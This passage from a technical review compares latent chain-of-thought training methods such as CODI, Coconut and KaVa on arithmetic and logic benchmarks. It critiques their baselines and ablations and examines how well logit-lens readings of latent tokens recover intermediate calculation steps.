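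### Flexible alignment in rough order

To prevent both patterns, Li and colleagues propose a looser pairing in which several trace tokens can share a latent token and one trace token can inform several latent tokens. They place learned reference vectors, or prototypes, between the two sequences. With GPT-2, they use six latent tokens and 24 prototypes. A small shared network maps each latent token and each trace state into the same space. A balancing procedure then assigns each of them to a mixture of prototypes while keeping all prototypes in roughly equal use.

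Let $q_j$ be the assignment of trace token $j$ and $r_i$ that of latent token $i$. The strength of their match is

$$m_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot r_i}{\tau} - \alpha\left(\frac{j-1}{N_C-1} - \frac{i-1}{N_L-1}\right)^2,$$

where $N_L$ is the number of latent tokens and $\tau = 0.3$. The first term is large when the two use the same prototypes. The second is a penalty for being at different relative positions. A softmax turns the match strengths for each trace token into weights $a_{ji}$ over the latent tokens, and the main loss asks the weighted latent tokens to predict that trace token's prototypes:

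$$\mathcal{L}_{c\to l} = -\frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{j=1}^{N_C}\sum_{p} q_{jp}\,\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N_L} a_{ji}\,\phi_{ip}\Big).$$

Here $\phi_{ip}$ is the probability of prototype $p$ for latent token $i$. A second loss trains prediction in the opposite direction, from the trace to the latent tokens.

The position penalty encourages a rough order among the steps but doesn't enforce it. For GPT-2, $\alpha$ starts at 2, so matching the first trace token with the last latent token lowers the match strength by at most 2. The similarity term can reach 3.3, which is enough to outweigh the penalty. $\alpha$ falls to zero over training, after which the loss no longer favours any order, so any order that remains is one the model has already learned.

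On GSM8k, the method scored 44.4% with GPT-2, compared with 42.1% for SIM-CoT and 40.9% for CODI in the same experiments. With Llama 1B, the scores were 56.6%, 56.0% and 53.9%, respectively. The method doesn't need marked steps, so Li and colleagues could also apply it to MATH, a set of competition problems with solutions in ordinary prose. Qwen3-4B solved 19.6% of these problems with the new method, 17.6% with CODI and 38.6% with written reasoning, so the additional targets closed about a tenth of the gap between CODI and written reasoning.

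The component tests on GPT-2 suggest that little of the improvement comes from enforcing the order of the steps. Removing the position penalty lowered GSM8k accuracy only from 44.4% to 43.8%. LoRi's results also suggest this, since its trace loss ignores order. At least on these problems, a model can improve its answers without a training signal that keeps the steps in order.

Another test raises doubts about the trace targets. According to the paper's description of the gradients, the second loss updates only the prototypes and the small mapping network. Without the main loss, the trace targets should therefore not affect the language model, and training should be equivalent to CODI. Yet that version scored 42.2% on GSM8k, 1.4 points above CODI, and averaged 47.9% across four test sets, 2.3 points above CODI. The full method's average advantage was 4.3 points, so about half of it seems to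 come from something other than the trace targets, such as different training settings or chance.

### The case against prescribing the trace

Targets at every position train the student to imitate even the choices in a written trace that have nothing to do with the calculation. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) objects that such targets impose the teacher's wording on the student. The sentence version of a trace contains the same calculations as the equation version but is more than twice as long, so over half of its tokens are there for readability, and a student with a few latent tokens has little room for them.

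*LPG* argues this more narrowly. It accepts the teacher's tokens as a reasonable target in mathematics, where the answer follows from definite intermediate values. In safety moderation, however, many differently worded analyses support the same verdict, so it argues that forcing latent tokens to reproduce one of them would constrain them for no benefit. LPG's own summary loss still trains on particular words, but the target text is shorter and keeps only the intent and the relevant rules.

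The order of terms in an equation can also be arbitrary. Kuzina and colleagues describe a problem about two televisions at $650 each, where the first step could be 650×2 or 2×650. In written reasoning, the model chooses an order when it generates its first token. With latent tokens, it never has to choose. Their model's first latent token had 650 as its top candidate and 2 as its second, and the model still gave the right answer. This is the same ambiguity as in the history and literature books example, and it causes the most trouble for methods that assign a separate target to every position.

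If the teacher's wording did serious harm, KaVa should lose more accuracy than CODI when the traces change from equations to sentences, since CODI has no targets in the trace. KaVa lost much less than CODI on Llama 1B (0.8 points against 5.9) but slightly more on Llama 3B (5.7 against 5.1). KaVa's token selection may protect it by leaving out some of the filler before matching. Kuzina and colleagues could test this against a simpler version that kept only the first 24 tokens of the trace, and they report that choosing tokens by attention and diversity together worked best.

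For short arithmetic, the objection has not shown up as a consistent loss of accuracy. It is stronger for tasks with many valid ways to reach an answer, such as planning or moderation, where the loose targets of LoRi or LPG seem a better choice. For anyone inspecting the model, though, the most useful property of strict targets is knowing in advance where a particular step should be, and loose targets lack this.

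## Measuring accuracy and whether the latent tokens earn it

Researchers usually judge a latent reasoning method by comparing its GSM8k accuracy with that of written reasoning and direct answering. CODI does well on both comparisons, especially with GPT-2. But unlike CODI, the direct-answering model usually hasn't been trained on reasoning traces, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the latent tokens contribute.

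### CODI's reported accuracy

Shen and colleagues also tested their models on three problem sets that were not used for training: SVAMP (simple word problems with small variations), MultiArith (problems with several steps), and GSM8K-Hard. The models in the second row below were trained on traces written in full sentences, and those in all the other rows were trained on equations.

| Test set | GPT-2, direct | GPT-2, CODI | GPT-2, written | Llama 1B, direct | Llama 1B, CODI | Llama 1B, written |
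|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| GSM8k, sentence traces | 19.1% | 35.3% | 34.8% | 30.9% | 49.7% | 54.1% |
| SVAMP | 16.4% | 42.9% | 41.8% | 44.1% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| GSM8K-Hard | 4.3% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 7.1% | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| MultiArith | 41.1% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% | 96.1% | 99.3% |

With GPT-2, CODI solved about five fewer of the 1,319 GSM8k problems than written reasoning did, and with Llama it solved about 79 fewer. In the preprint's abstract, Shen and colleagues claimed without qualification that CODI matches written reasoning on GSM8k, but in the published abstract they limited the claim to "the GPT-2 scale".

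Both abstracts also report that CODI beat the previous best method, Coconut, by 28.2%. That gain is relative to Coconut's score of 34.1%. CODI scored 43.7%, which is 9.6 points higher. Shen and colleagues took the 34.1% from Coconut's original paper. When Wei and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2, CODI scored 42.0% and Coconut 36.6%, a relative gain of 15%.

On the three other test sets, GPT-2 scored slightly higher with CODI than with written reasoning, by about one problem on GSM8K-Hard, 1.1 points on SVAMP and 2.1 points on MultiArith. Shen and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, since the student had memorised much less of its training data. But the Llama student scored lower on all three sets than the model that wrote out its reasoning, despite having memorised a little less, so less memorisation doesn't reliably lead to better results on new problems.

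### Speed

Shen and colleagues measured the average time per GSM8k problem, and by that measure CODI is about 2.7 times as fast as writing out equations and about six times as fast as writing out sentences.

| Model | Direct | CODI | Written equations | Written sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.035 s | 0.062 s | 0.17 s | 0.36 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.16 s | 0.27 s | 0.73 s | 1.62 s |

The "3.1x compression" in the abstract is a different measure, the 25 tokens of GPT-2's average written trace divided by CODI's eight positions.

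Kuzina and colleagues counted passes through the model instead, which doesn't depend on the hardware. Llama 3.2 3B needed 11.5 passes per problem with CODI and 31.6 with written equations, again a ratio of about 2.7. It needed 6.1 when answering directly.

CODI took 77% longer than direct answering with GPT-2 and 69% longer with Llama 1B. If the same model could answer as accurately without latent tokens, that extra time would be wasted.

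### Other measurements, up to 8 billion parameters

Several groups have since measured CODI on GSM8k. The last column below gives the share of the gap between direct answering and written reasoning that CODI closes,

$$\frac{\text{CODI} - \text{direct}}{\text{written} - \text{direct}}.$$

All the models trained on equations.

| Model | Measured by | Direct | CODI | Written | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
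| GPT-2 | Shen and colleagues | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 98% |
| GPT-2 | Wei and colleagues | 19.1% | 42.0% | 42.7% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 16.8% | 42.2% | 41.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Kuzina and colleagues | 31.5% | 37.5% | 50.6% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Shen and colleagues | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wei and colleagues | 28.8% | 52.7% | 58.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 30.1% | 56.0% | 59.4% | 88% |
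| Llama 3.2 3B | Wei and colleagues | 38.3% | 60.8% | 71.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Kuzina and colleagues | 41.7% | 61.0% | 73.2% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wei and colleagues | 39.5% | 61.1% | 71.7% | 67% |

The GPT-2 result holds up well, although not all of these measurements are independent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Shen and colleagues' released GPT-2 checkpoint rather than training their own. They got 42.2% instead of 43.7%, so a difference of 1.5 points can arise without retraining. Wei and colleagues list the same direct-answer scores for GPT-2 as Shen and colleagues on all four test sets, so they probably copied those scores.

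Latent reasoning trails written reasoning by more in larger models, with a gap of 3 to 6 points at 1 billion parameters and 11 to 12 at 3 billion. Going from 3 to 8 billion barely improves either method, which suggests that the training data has become the limit. CODI's settings were developed on the two smallest models in its paper, so tuning them on larger models might narrow the gap. Matching written reasoning may also be easier with GPT-2 because its written reasoning is weak.

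How CODI compares with written reasoning on new problems depends heavily on the written baseline. For Llama 3B on SVAMP, Wei and colleagues report 73.3% for CODI and 71.0% for written reasoning, while Kuzina and colleagues report 72.4% and 78.0%. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the written baselines, which differ by 7 points, while the CODI scores differ by 0.9.

CODI can also make a model less accurate than direct answering. Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with CODI on sentence traces, scored 20.2% on GSM8K, compared with 31.5% for direct answering. It also scored lower on GSM8K-Hard (4.9% vs. 7.4%) and SVAMP (33.3% vs. 34.5%). Poor settings may be the cause, but anyone who skipped the direct-answer comparison would have missed the problem.

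### Why the usual baseline is unfair

The model that answers directly trains only on questions and answers. CODI also learns to write out reasoning, through the teacher loss, and this could improve its answers even when it writes no reasoning. Cywinski and colleagues argue that this confounds the comparison. On Llama 1B, CODI's 24.7-point lead over direct answering could come from the latent tokens, from training on written reasoning, or from both.

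The amount of training can differ too. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their GPT-2 baselines for 25 epochs, whereas CODI's standard GPT-2 settings use 40.

To separate these effects, Cywinski and colleagues trained a single Llama 3.2 1B model to answer in three modes. In direct-answer mode, the marker that ends reasoning comes right after the question. In written mode, the reasoning trace sits between a start marker and that end marker. In latent mode, six latent tokens replace the trace. All three modes use the same weights, so any difference in accuracy must come from what happens between the question and the answer.

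Dilgren and Wiegreffe, in their version of the experiment, train such a model by adding one term to CODI's complete training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{three-mode}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CODI}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss on the answer when no trace or latent tokens come before it, and $\delta$ is its weight.

Cywinski and colleagues trained for ten epochs on about 40 million tokens from GSM8k and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. They give error margins but don't explain what the margins cover.

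| Test set | Direct | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 36.7 ± 0.4% | 41.6 ± 0.8% | 42.1 ± 0.4% |
| MultiArith | 67.8 ± 0.6% | 83.3 ± 1.5% | 80.4 ± 0.6% |
| SVAMP | 45.8 ± 0.5% | 48.5 ± 0.4% | 48.5 ± 0.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2 ± 0.3% | 66.9 ± 0.5% | 64.8 ± 0.7% |

Latent reasoning beat direct answering by 15.6 points on MultiArith but by only 4.9 points on GSM8k. It brought no gain on CommonsenseQA, where written reasoning lowered accuracy. This pattern makes sense if the latent tokens help mainly with calculations that need several steps.

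### Stopping the latent reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether ordinary CODI models need all their latent tokens. They inserted the end marker after zero to five latent tokens and compared the answer with the one the model gave after six. They mainly measured how much of the reasoning the model needs before its answer stops changing. For comparison, they removed whole steps from the end of written traces.

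The tests covered arithmetic and two sets of logic problems, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The logic problems consist of statements about invented categories, such as "Every yerpus is a yimpus", and the model has to work out whether a named individual belongs to a given category. PrOntoQA problems take six steps, while ProsQA problems take three to six but generally have more misleading paths.

| Dataset | CODI, GPT-2 | CODI, Llama 1B | Written, GPT-2 | Written, Llama 1B |
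|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | 53.6% | 37.7% | 99.3% | 90.6% |
| PrOntoQA | 0.5% | 0.7% | 47.1% | 54.7% |
| ProsQA | 4.0% | 0.7% | 97.7% | 74.7% |

On arithmetic, the GPT-2 model needed an average of 3.2 of its six latent tokens, and the Llama model needed 2.3. The number varied widely between problems, with standard deviations of about two tokens. On the logic problems, both models almost always gave the same answer with or without latent tokens.

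Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut solves such logic problems by searching several paths at once in its latent tokens. But Coconut models also needed essentially none of those tokens in this test. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the model might still do some kind of search while it processes the question.

For the arithmetic problems, early stopping probably understates how many latent tokens a difficult problem needs. The test set includes short problems, and a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout counts as needing none. Cywinski and colleagues varied the number of latent steps on problems that all require three calculations, and their model's accuracy rose markedly at the fifth step but did not improve with a sixth.

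An unchanged answer is also easier to interpret than a changed one. Ordinary CODI always trains with six latent tokens, so stopping after two could change the answer simply because the model was never trained to stop there.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this difficulty in another test. They kept six latent tokens but replaced each with the average vector at its position over the validation set, which removes any information specific to the problem. On GSM8k, accuracy fell by 31.5 points for GPT-2 and 25.0 for Llama 1B. On PrOntoQA and ProsQA, it changed by at most 0.2 points.

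Subtracting these drops from the original scores leaves Llama at 31.0%, close to the 30.1% of a model trained only to answer directly. GPT-2 falls to 10.7%, well below the 16.8% of its direct-answer counterpart. The average vectors therefore seem to interfere with GPT-2 as well as remove information, so the full drop overstates what its latent tokens contribute. Even so, the latent tokens of ordinary CODI models clearly matter on arithmetic.

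The same can't be true of ProsQA, where CODI on Llama 1B scored 99.0%, compared with 87.8% for a model trained to answer directly and 95.2% for one trained to write out its reasoning. CODI keeps its 11-point lead over direct answering when its latent tokens contain nothing about the problem, so the lead must come from training.

### Three-mode models on arithmetic and logic

To confirm this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained three-mode versions of CODI separately on each dataset.

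| Dataset and model | Direct | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| GSM8k-Aug, Llama 1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 | 94.5% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama 1B | 93.4% | 93.4% | 99.6% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| ProsQA, Llama 1B | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

On the logic problems, the direct and latent modes score within 0.4 points of each other. Llama's direct-answer accuracy on ProsQA rose from 87.8% to 96.8% when the model also trained on the other two modes, and this gain accounts for most of CODI's apparent advantage.

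On GSM8k-Aug, latent reasoning scores 5.9 points higher than direct answering for GPT-2 but 2.4 points lower for Llama. Both results are far below ordinary CODI's leads of about 25 points over separately trained models. The scores before and after adding the direct-answer mode suggest that CODI's accuracy does not come almost entirely from training on traces, although these gaps alone would imply that it does.

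| Model | Direct, trained alone | Direct, three-mode | Latent, ordinary CODI | Latent, three-mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16.8% | 27.8% | 42.2% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1% | 36.1% | 56.0% | 33.7% |

For Llama, latent reasoning's lead over direct answers shrank by 28.3 points. Only 6.0 points came from better direct answers, and the other 22.3 came from worse latent reasoning. For GPT-2, better direct answers account for 11.0 points and worse latent reasoning for 8.5. The Llama control therefore mostly measures a model whose latent reasoning has deteriorated, so its result may not apply to ordinary CODI.

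The same problem affects the experiment by Cywinski and colleagues. Their latent mode scored 41.6%, 14 points below the published result for CODI on the same base model, while their direct mode scored only 5.8 points above the published baseline. Differences in training data may explain some of these gaps.

One plausible cause is that the direct-answer loss trains the model to answer without latent tokens, and the model can still do this in latent mode by ignoring them. Once it gets many answers this way, the student loss provides a weaker training signal for improving the latent tokens. Lowering the weight on the direct-answer loss would test this explanation. Latent accuracy should recover if competition between the modes is the cause.

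A rough alternative is to compare the latent mode of ordinary CODI with the direct mode of the three-mode model, since both models trained on traces. By this comparison, the latent tokens add about 14 points of accuracy with GPT-2 and 20 with Llama 1B. These estimates could be too high, because learning three modes at once may also have lowered the direct mode's accuracy.

### Why the two Llama results differ

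Cywinski and colleagues found that latent reasoning raised Llama 1B's accuracy on GSM8k by 4.9 points over direct mode, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Their models scored about the same in direct mode, at 36.7% and 36.1%. A good explanation of the disagreement has to account for why Cywinski and colleagues' model scored 7.9 points higher than the other in latent mode but 11.5 points lower in written mode.

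Training data may partly explain the different results. Cywinski and colleagues mixed arithmetic with CommonsenseQA, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained on GSM8k-Aug alone. A mixture could leave less capacity for writing out calculations, which would lower the score with written reasoning, but there is no obvious reason it would improve latent reasoning.

Another possibility is that the losses were weighted differently. Dilgren and Wiegreffe gave the three answer losses equal weight and the matching loss a weight of 20. Cywinski and colleagues say they followed CODI's most important settings but don't give a weight for the added direct-answer loss. A smaller weight on that loss could have protected the latent mode.

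The choice of checkpoint could also matter. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the one with the highest harmonic mean of the three accuracies on the validation set,

$$H = \frac{3}{1/A_{\text{direct}} + 1/A_{\text{latent}} + 1/A_{\text{written}}}.$$

Computed from the final test scores, $H$ is 39.5% for their model and 40.0% for the one trained by Cywinski and colleagues. The rule would hardly distinguish the two, although only one of them has useful latent reasoning. With just 500 validation problems, chance could easily decide between checkpoints that differ this little.

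Finally, the reversal could be partly chance. A difference of 2.4 points is 32 test problems. If exactly one of the two modes was correct on a fifth of the test problems, the difference would be two standard deviations, before allowing for variation between training runs. Dilgren and Wiegreffe appear to have trained only one model for each setting, and Ning and colleagues found CODI's training unstable on this base model. It is still unclear whether latent tokens help a three-mode Llama on arithmetic.

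### A comparison worth running

A fairer baseline for CODI is a separate model with the same training but no latent tokens. It still learns to write out reasoning, and its activations at the colon are still trained to match the teacher's, but in student mode it answers straight after the question. Both models should train for the same number of epochs, with the learning rate and matching-loss weight tuned separately for each. Unlike the three-mode control, this baseline doesn't add a competing task to the CODI model.

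The difference between the two models' accuracy is the effect of adding latent tokens. Replacing CODI's latent tokens with their averages shows whether the answer depends on problem-specific information in them.

| CODI against the version without latent tokens | Accuracy with averaged latent tokens | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | Falls | Problem-specific information in the latent tokens improves the answers |
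| Clearly better | Unchanged | Training with latent tokens helped, or the extra positions do, but their contents don't matter |
| About the same | Falls | CODI relies on its latent tokens, but a model can learn to do without them |
| About the same | Unchanged | The latent tokens add only delay |
| Clearly worse | Either | The latent tokens are making training harder, so the settings need work or the model should answer directly |

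If averaging makes no difference, you can use a third model with six learned filler tokens to test whether extra positions help. In the third row, the version without latent tokens is the better choice for speed.

Both models should answer the same test problems. Let $b$ be the number of problems that only CODI solves and $c$ the number that only the other model solves. If the two models are equally good, $b - c$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. With $b = 164$ and $c = 100$, CODI leads by 64 problems, or 4.9 points on GSM8k, which is almost four standard deviations. This standard deviation reflects only the choice of test problems. Accuracy can also vary between training runs, so each model needs at least three runs with different seeds.

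A three-mode model is still useful when one system has to offer both quick answers and latent reasoning. If its latent mode is more accurate than its direct mode, the latent tokens help that model. If it isn't, the next step is to compare its latent accuracy with ordinary CODI's. A large drop, like the 22 points for Llama, means that adding the direct mode has damaged latent reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about CODI trained in the usual way.

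The results should also be broken down by the number of steps in each problem, because GSM8k contains many short problems that a model may be able to solve directly, and these can hide a gain on longer ones. Cywinski and colleagues found a much larger benefit on MultiArith than on SVAMP, which shows how much the choice of problems can change the measured benefit.

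## Reading intermediate results from the latent tokens

Replacing CODI's latent tokens with averages lowered its accuracy on arithmetic by at least 25 points, so the tokens must carry information specific to each problem. No loss trains the tokens to resemble words, but when researchers convert them into words, many contain the numbers that a written solution would.

### The logit lens

The usual way to make this conversion is the logit lens. It applies the model's own output head to a hidden state that the model never meant to turn into text. For the last-layer state $s_k$ at one position,

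$$u = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(s_k), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(u),$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest probabilities in $p$ are the reading. Researchers can apply the same calculation to the state after an earlier layer.

As an invented example, take a normalised state of (1, 0, −1) and a vocabulary of three tokens.

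| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (2, 1, −2) | 4 | 86.7% |
| 16 | (1, 3, −1) | 2 | 11.7% |
| comma | (1, 5, 1) | 0 | 1.6% |

The lens would list 8 first and 16 second.

CODI gives seven readings per problem, the first at the start marker and the other six at the latent tokens.

Cywinski and colleagues used the lens to find the 8 and the 16 in the running example. The 24 did not appear, which makes sense because the training traces leave out the last step. Across all their templates, the intermediate results had high probabilities even when the model's answer was wrong.

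A blog post, *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, repeats the test with the same model and question, and the plain lens again shows only 8 and 16. The post also tries a tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before projecting onto the vocabulary. That lens shows a 10 at several positions, which the post treats as the final answer, but the correct answer is 24. The 10 could come from 5×2 or from 3+5+2, and neither is a step in the expected solution. The lens doesn't show which calculation produced a number, so it is easy to infer too much from a match.

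### CODI's own test

Shen and colleagues show the readings for a problem about a man who walks 4 miles on Monday and 6 times as many on Tuesday, and has walked 41 miles in total by Wednesday. The steps are 4×6=24, 4+24=28 and 41−28=13.

| Reading | Position | Leading candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker | 24, 16, 26, 21 |
| 2 | First latent token | Punctuation |
| 3 | Second latent token | 28, 32, 24 |
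| 4 | Third latent token | Punctuation |
| 5 | Fourth latent token | 28, 32, 30 |
| 6 | Fifth latent token | Punctuation |
| 7 | Sixth latent token | 28, 32, 30 |

The model correctly answers 13. It already has the 24 at the start marker, before it produces any latent tokens, so one pass over the question was enough for the first step. The six latent tokens add only one new visible result, the 28.

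To see whether this pattern is general, Shen and colleagues compared the decoded results with those in the reference trace for the problems that CODI answered correctly. A result counted as a match if it was among the top five candidates. The results matched for 97.1% of problems with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three.

The decline could occur even if later results are no harder to read. If a problem counts as a match only when every result appears, and the results appear independently, then 83.9% and 75.0% correspond to about 92% and 91% per result.

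The bigger weakness is that the test covers only correct answers. If the reference results appeared just as often when the model was wrong, we would learn little from them about how it gets answers right. Shen and colleagues don't report how often an unrelated trace would match, though seven readings with five candidates each provide up to 35 chances to find a small number. They also don't report whether the results appeared in the right order.

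### What the latent tokens attend to

Next to each reading, Shen and colleagues list the roughly ten tokens that received the most attention at that position. These often include the operands of the decoded step. In the walking problem, the third reading is 28, and the model attends there to the 4 in the question and to the earlier position where 24 appeared.

These lists aren't very selective, though. At the start marker, where the model only has to multiply 4 by 6, the list also contains 41. It therefore includes every number in the question and can't show which two the model used.

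*CODI* doesn't explain how to combine the attention of many heads into one list. One of its authors later confirmed that the attention was averaged over all layers and heads, and an independent reproduction on GPT-2 that used this method obtained similar maps. Intermediate results again appeared at the odd-numbered readings and seemingly random characters at the even-numbered ones. At the even-numbered positions, the model attended mostly to the previous position. When it later used a result, it attended to the even-numbered position after the result rather than the one where the result was readable.

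The architecture accounts for at least part of this pattern. Later positions can't attend to a last-layer state, because each layer computes its keys and values from its input. The 24 that the lens shows at the start marker can therefore reach later positions only by becoming the first latent token. The second reading, which looks meaningless, comes from the position that received this token as its input.

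Dilgren and Wiegreffe see the same alternation in CODI on GPT-2. On Llama, some readings also contain results and others don't, but the two kinds don't clearly alternate.

### Training GPT-2 on the decoded results

If the latent tokens decode into intermediate results, CODI might be doing no more than a model that writes a very short trace. Shen and colleagues tested this by turning CODI's decoded results into text and training GPT-2 to write it. One version contained only the results, such as "20, 7, 27", followed by the answer 9. The other also included the operators that sometimes appeared among the candidates.

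| GPT-2 trained on | GSM8k accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 19.1% |
| Decoded results as text | 34.0% |
| Decoded operators and results as text | 35.7% |
| CODI | 43.7% |
| Full written equations | 44.1% |

Shen and colleagues infer that distillation gives CODI richer information than it could get by imitating intermediate results written in words. The latent tokens could hold more than the lens shows, such as several candidates for the same step.

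But the gap of eight to ten points may come from training instead. The text models learned only the shortened traces, whereas CODI also learns to write full equations. That task made a large difference in the ablations with a frozen teacher. The shortened traces probably also contained mistakes, since CODI answers only 81.5% of its training problems correctly. Training one GPT-2 on both the full and the shortened traces, with the shortened ones taken from the reference solutions, would remove both differences. If its accuracy with shortened traces were still well below CODI's, the case for richer information would be much stronger.

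However, intermediate results alone gave GPT-2 about 61% of CODI's improvement over direct answering, and adding the operators raised this to 67%. The numbers that the lens finds could therefore account for a large part of what the latent tokens contribute.

### Searching backwards for a known trace

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a stricter test on 1,194 GSM8k problems, using CODI and Coconut models built on GPT-2 and Llama 1B. They looked for a complete trace, in order, and included problems the models got wrong as well as those they got right.

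The search starts from the final answer and works backwards. In one problem, a man eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, and 4 yogurts cost $5. The trace is 2×30=60, 60÷4=15, 5×15=75. The correct answer, 75, must be among the top ten candidates where the model writes its answer. The search then looks for the operands of the last step, 5 and 15, at earlier readings. If it finds 15, it looks for the operands that produced it, 60 and 4, at still earlier readings, and so on. With CODI on GPT-2, 60 is the top candidate at the first reading, and 15 is the top candidate at the third, fifth and seventh. The 5 is missing from the latent readings, so the search succeeds only if it is allowed to take numbers directly from the question.

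The search ignores operators because the lens rarely shows them. A problem can have several valid solutions, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe accepted up to ten traces per problem, with a median of five. As a control, they searched for five traces of the same length taken from other problems.

| What the search looked for | Models | Complete trace found |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace, correct answers, question numbers allowed | Both CODI models and Coconut on Llama | 65–71% |
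| Valid trace, correct answers, question numbers allowed | Coconut on GPT-2 | 93% |
| Valid trace, correct answers, question numbers not allowed | Both CODI models and Coconut on Llama | 8–17% |
| Valid trace, correct answers, question numbers not allowed | Coconut on GPT-2 | 65% |
| Valid trace, wrong answers, question numbers allowed | All four models | 24–36% |
| Best of five unrelated traces, question numbers allowed | All four models | 2–8% |

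CODI's latent tokens therefore usually contain the intermediate results but not the operands that come from the question. In the running example, they would contain 8 and 16 but not 3, 5 or 2. The missing operands are not evidence against step-by-step calculation, because the model can attend to the question at every position and doesn't need to copy numbers from it.

The low rate for unrelated traces shows that ten candidates per reading are too few to match just any trace. The control is still fairly easy, because a trace from another problem mostly involves different numbers. A harder control would use wrong calculations on the same question's numbers, such as 30÷2=15 in the yogurt problem. That calculation gives a number that CODI does display, for a reason unrelated to the solution.

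The gap between right and wrong answers is also less informative than it looks, because the search requires the correct answer to be among the top ten candidates at the end. Correct answers meet this condition automatically. Only 49.9% of CODI's wrong answers with GPT-2 and 53.8% with Llama met it, and the search rejected the rest before checking any latent tokens. Among the wrong answers that met the condition, the share with a complete trace must lie between 45% and 72%, which could be nearly as high as for correct answers. So CODI may often have the right intermediate results and still get the final answer wrong, as Cywinski and colleagues also saw in their templates.

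When the search fails on a correct answer, the model may still have used a sensible method. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give examples from Coconut on GPT-2. In one, the model skipped an intermediate total and added three numbers at once in its last step, which none of the accepted traces did. In another, it had 30 where the trace had 30/100. The lens also reads only one token at a time, so they count the first non-zero part of a longer number as a match for the whole, such as "5" for 0.5. CODI on Llama also spreads its probability over far more tokens than the other three models. For a typical problem, it needs the top 5,000 tokens to reach 90% of the probability, while the others need at most ten. Its intermediate results may well be present but ranked too low to count.

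The search succeeds less often on longer problems. For CODI on GPT-2, it found a complete trace for 85% of correctly answered problems with two steps but only 20% with five. Some decline is expected because a two-step problem has one intermediate result and a five-step problem has four, but if each result were found independently 85% of the time, the rate for four would still be 52%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the models have a limited capacity for long traces. The alternating pattern may be one reason, because it leaves only four readings that normally contain numbers, just enough for a five-step problem. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* finds a similar limit on polynomial problems, where every step depends on the one before.

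### Searching forwards when the trace is unknown

Someone overseeing a model would rarely have the correct trace and would most want to see the reasoning behind wrong answers. For this case, Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a forward search, which proposes calculations that could explain each reading and tests them by changing the question.

The search treats the highest-ranked whole number at each reading as the result of a step. It lists the ways to get that number from two or three others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. These other numbers can come from the question, from earlier results or, with CODI, from the top ten candidates two readings back. To test a proposed step, the researchers change one of the numbers it depends on and run the model again. If the proposed step is right, the reading should change to the new result. The researchers run three such tests on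 each step.

A demonstration of the method uses CODI on Llama. In the example question, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The expected steps to find the total are 22−5=17, 22+17=39 and 39×10=390. The third reading is 17, which could come from 22−5 or from 5+22−10. Changing the question distinguishes between these two calculations.

| Change to the question | Expected from 5+22−10 | Expected from 22−5 | Third reading |
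|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Only 22−5 fits all four rows. The search also confirmed 22+17=39 at the fifth reading in all three tests, and 39×10=390 at the answer in two of three. It then worked back from the answer to assemble the three steps, which match the reference solution. The whole trace counts as verified if each step must pass one or two tests, but not if each must pass all three.

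But the other readings in the same example don't fit this order so neatly.

| Question | Second reading | Third reading | Fifth reading | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 17 | 39 | 390 |
| 22 becomes 23 | 41 | 18 | 41 | 410 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 40 | 16 | 40 | 400 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 39 | 17 | 39 | 780 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 37 | 16 | 37 | 367 |

The total, 39, is already visible at the second reading, before the 17 appears. The search discards it because it can't build 39 from the numbers available so far. When the 5 in the problem is changed to 6, the third reading correctly changes to 16, which should lead to 22+16=38. Instead the fifth reading is 40, the same wrong total visible at the second, and the model answers 400. In this problem, at least, the model doesn't seem to compute the total from the third reading. It could have computed 17 in its lower layers before the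 second reading, or found the total directly as 22+22−5. One example isn't enough to establish how CODI usually works, but it shows that a verified trace can list the steps in an order the model didn't follow.
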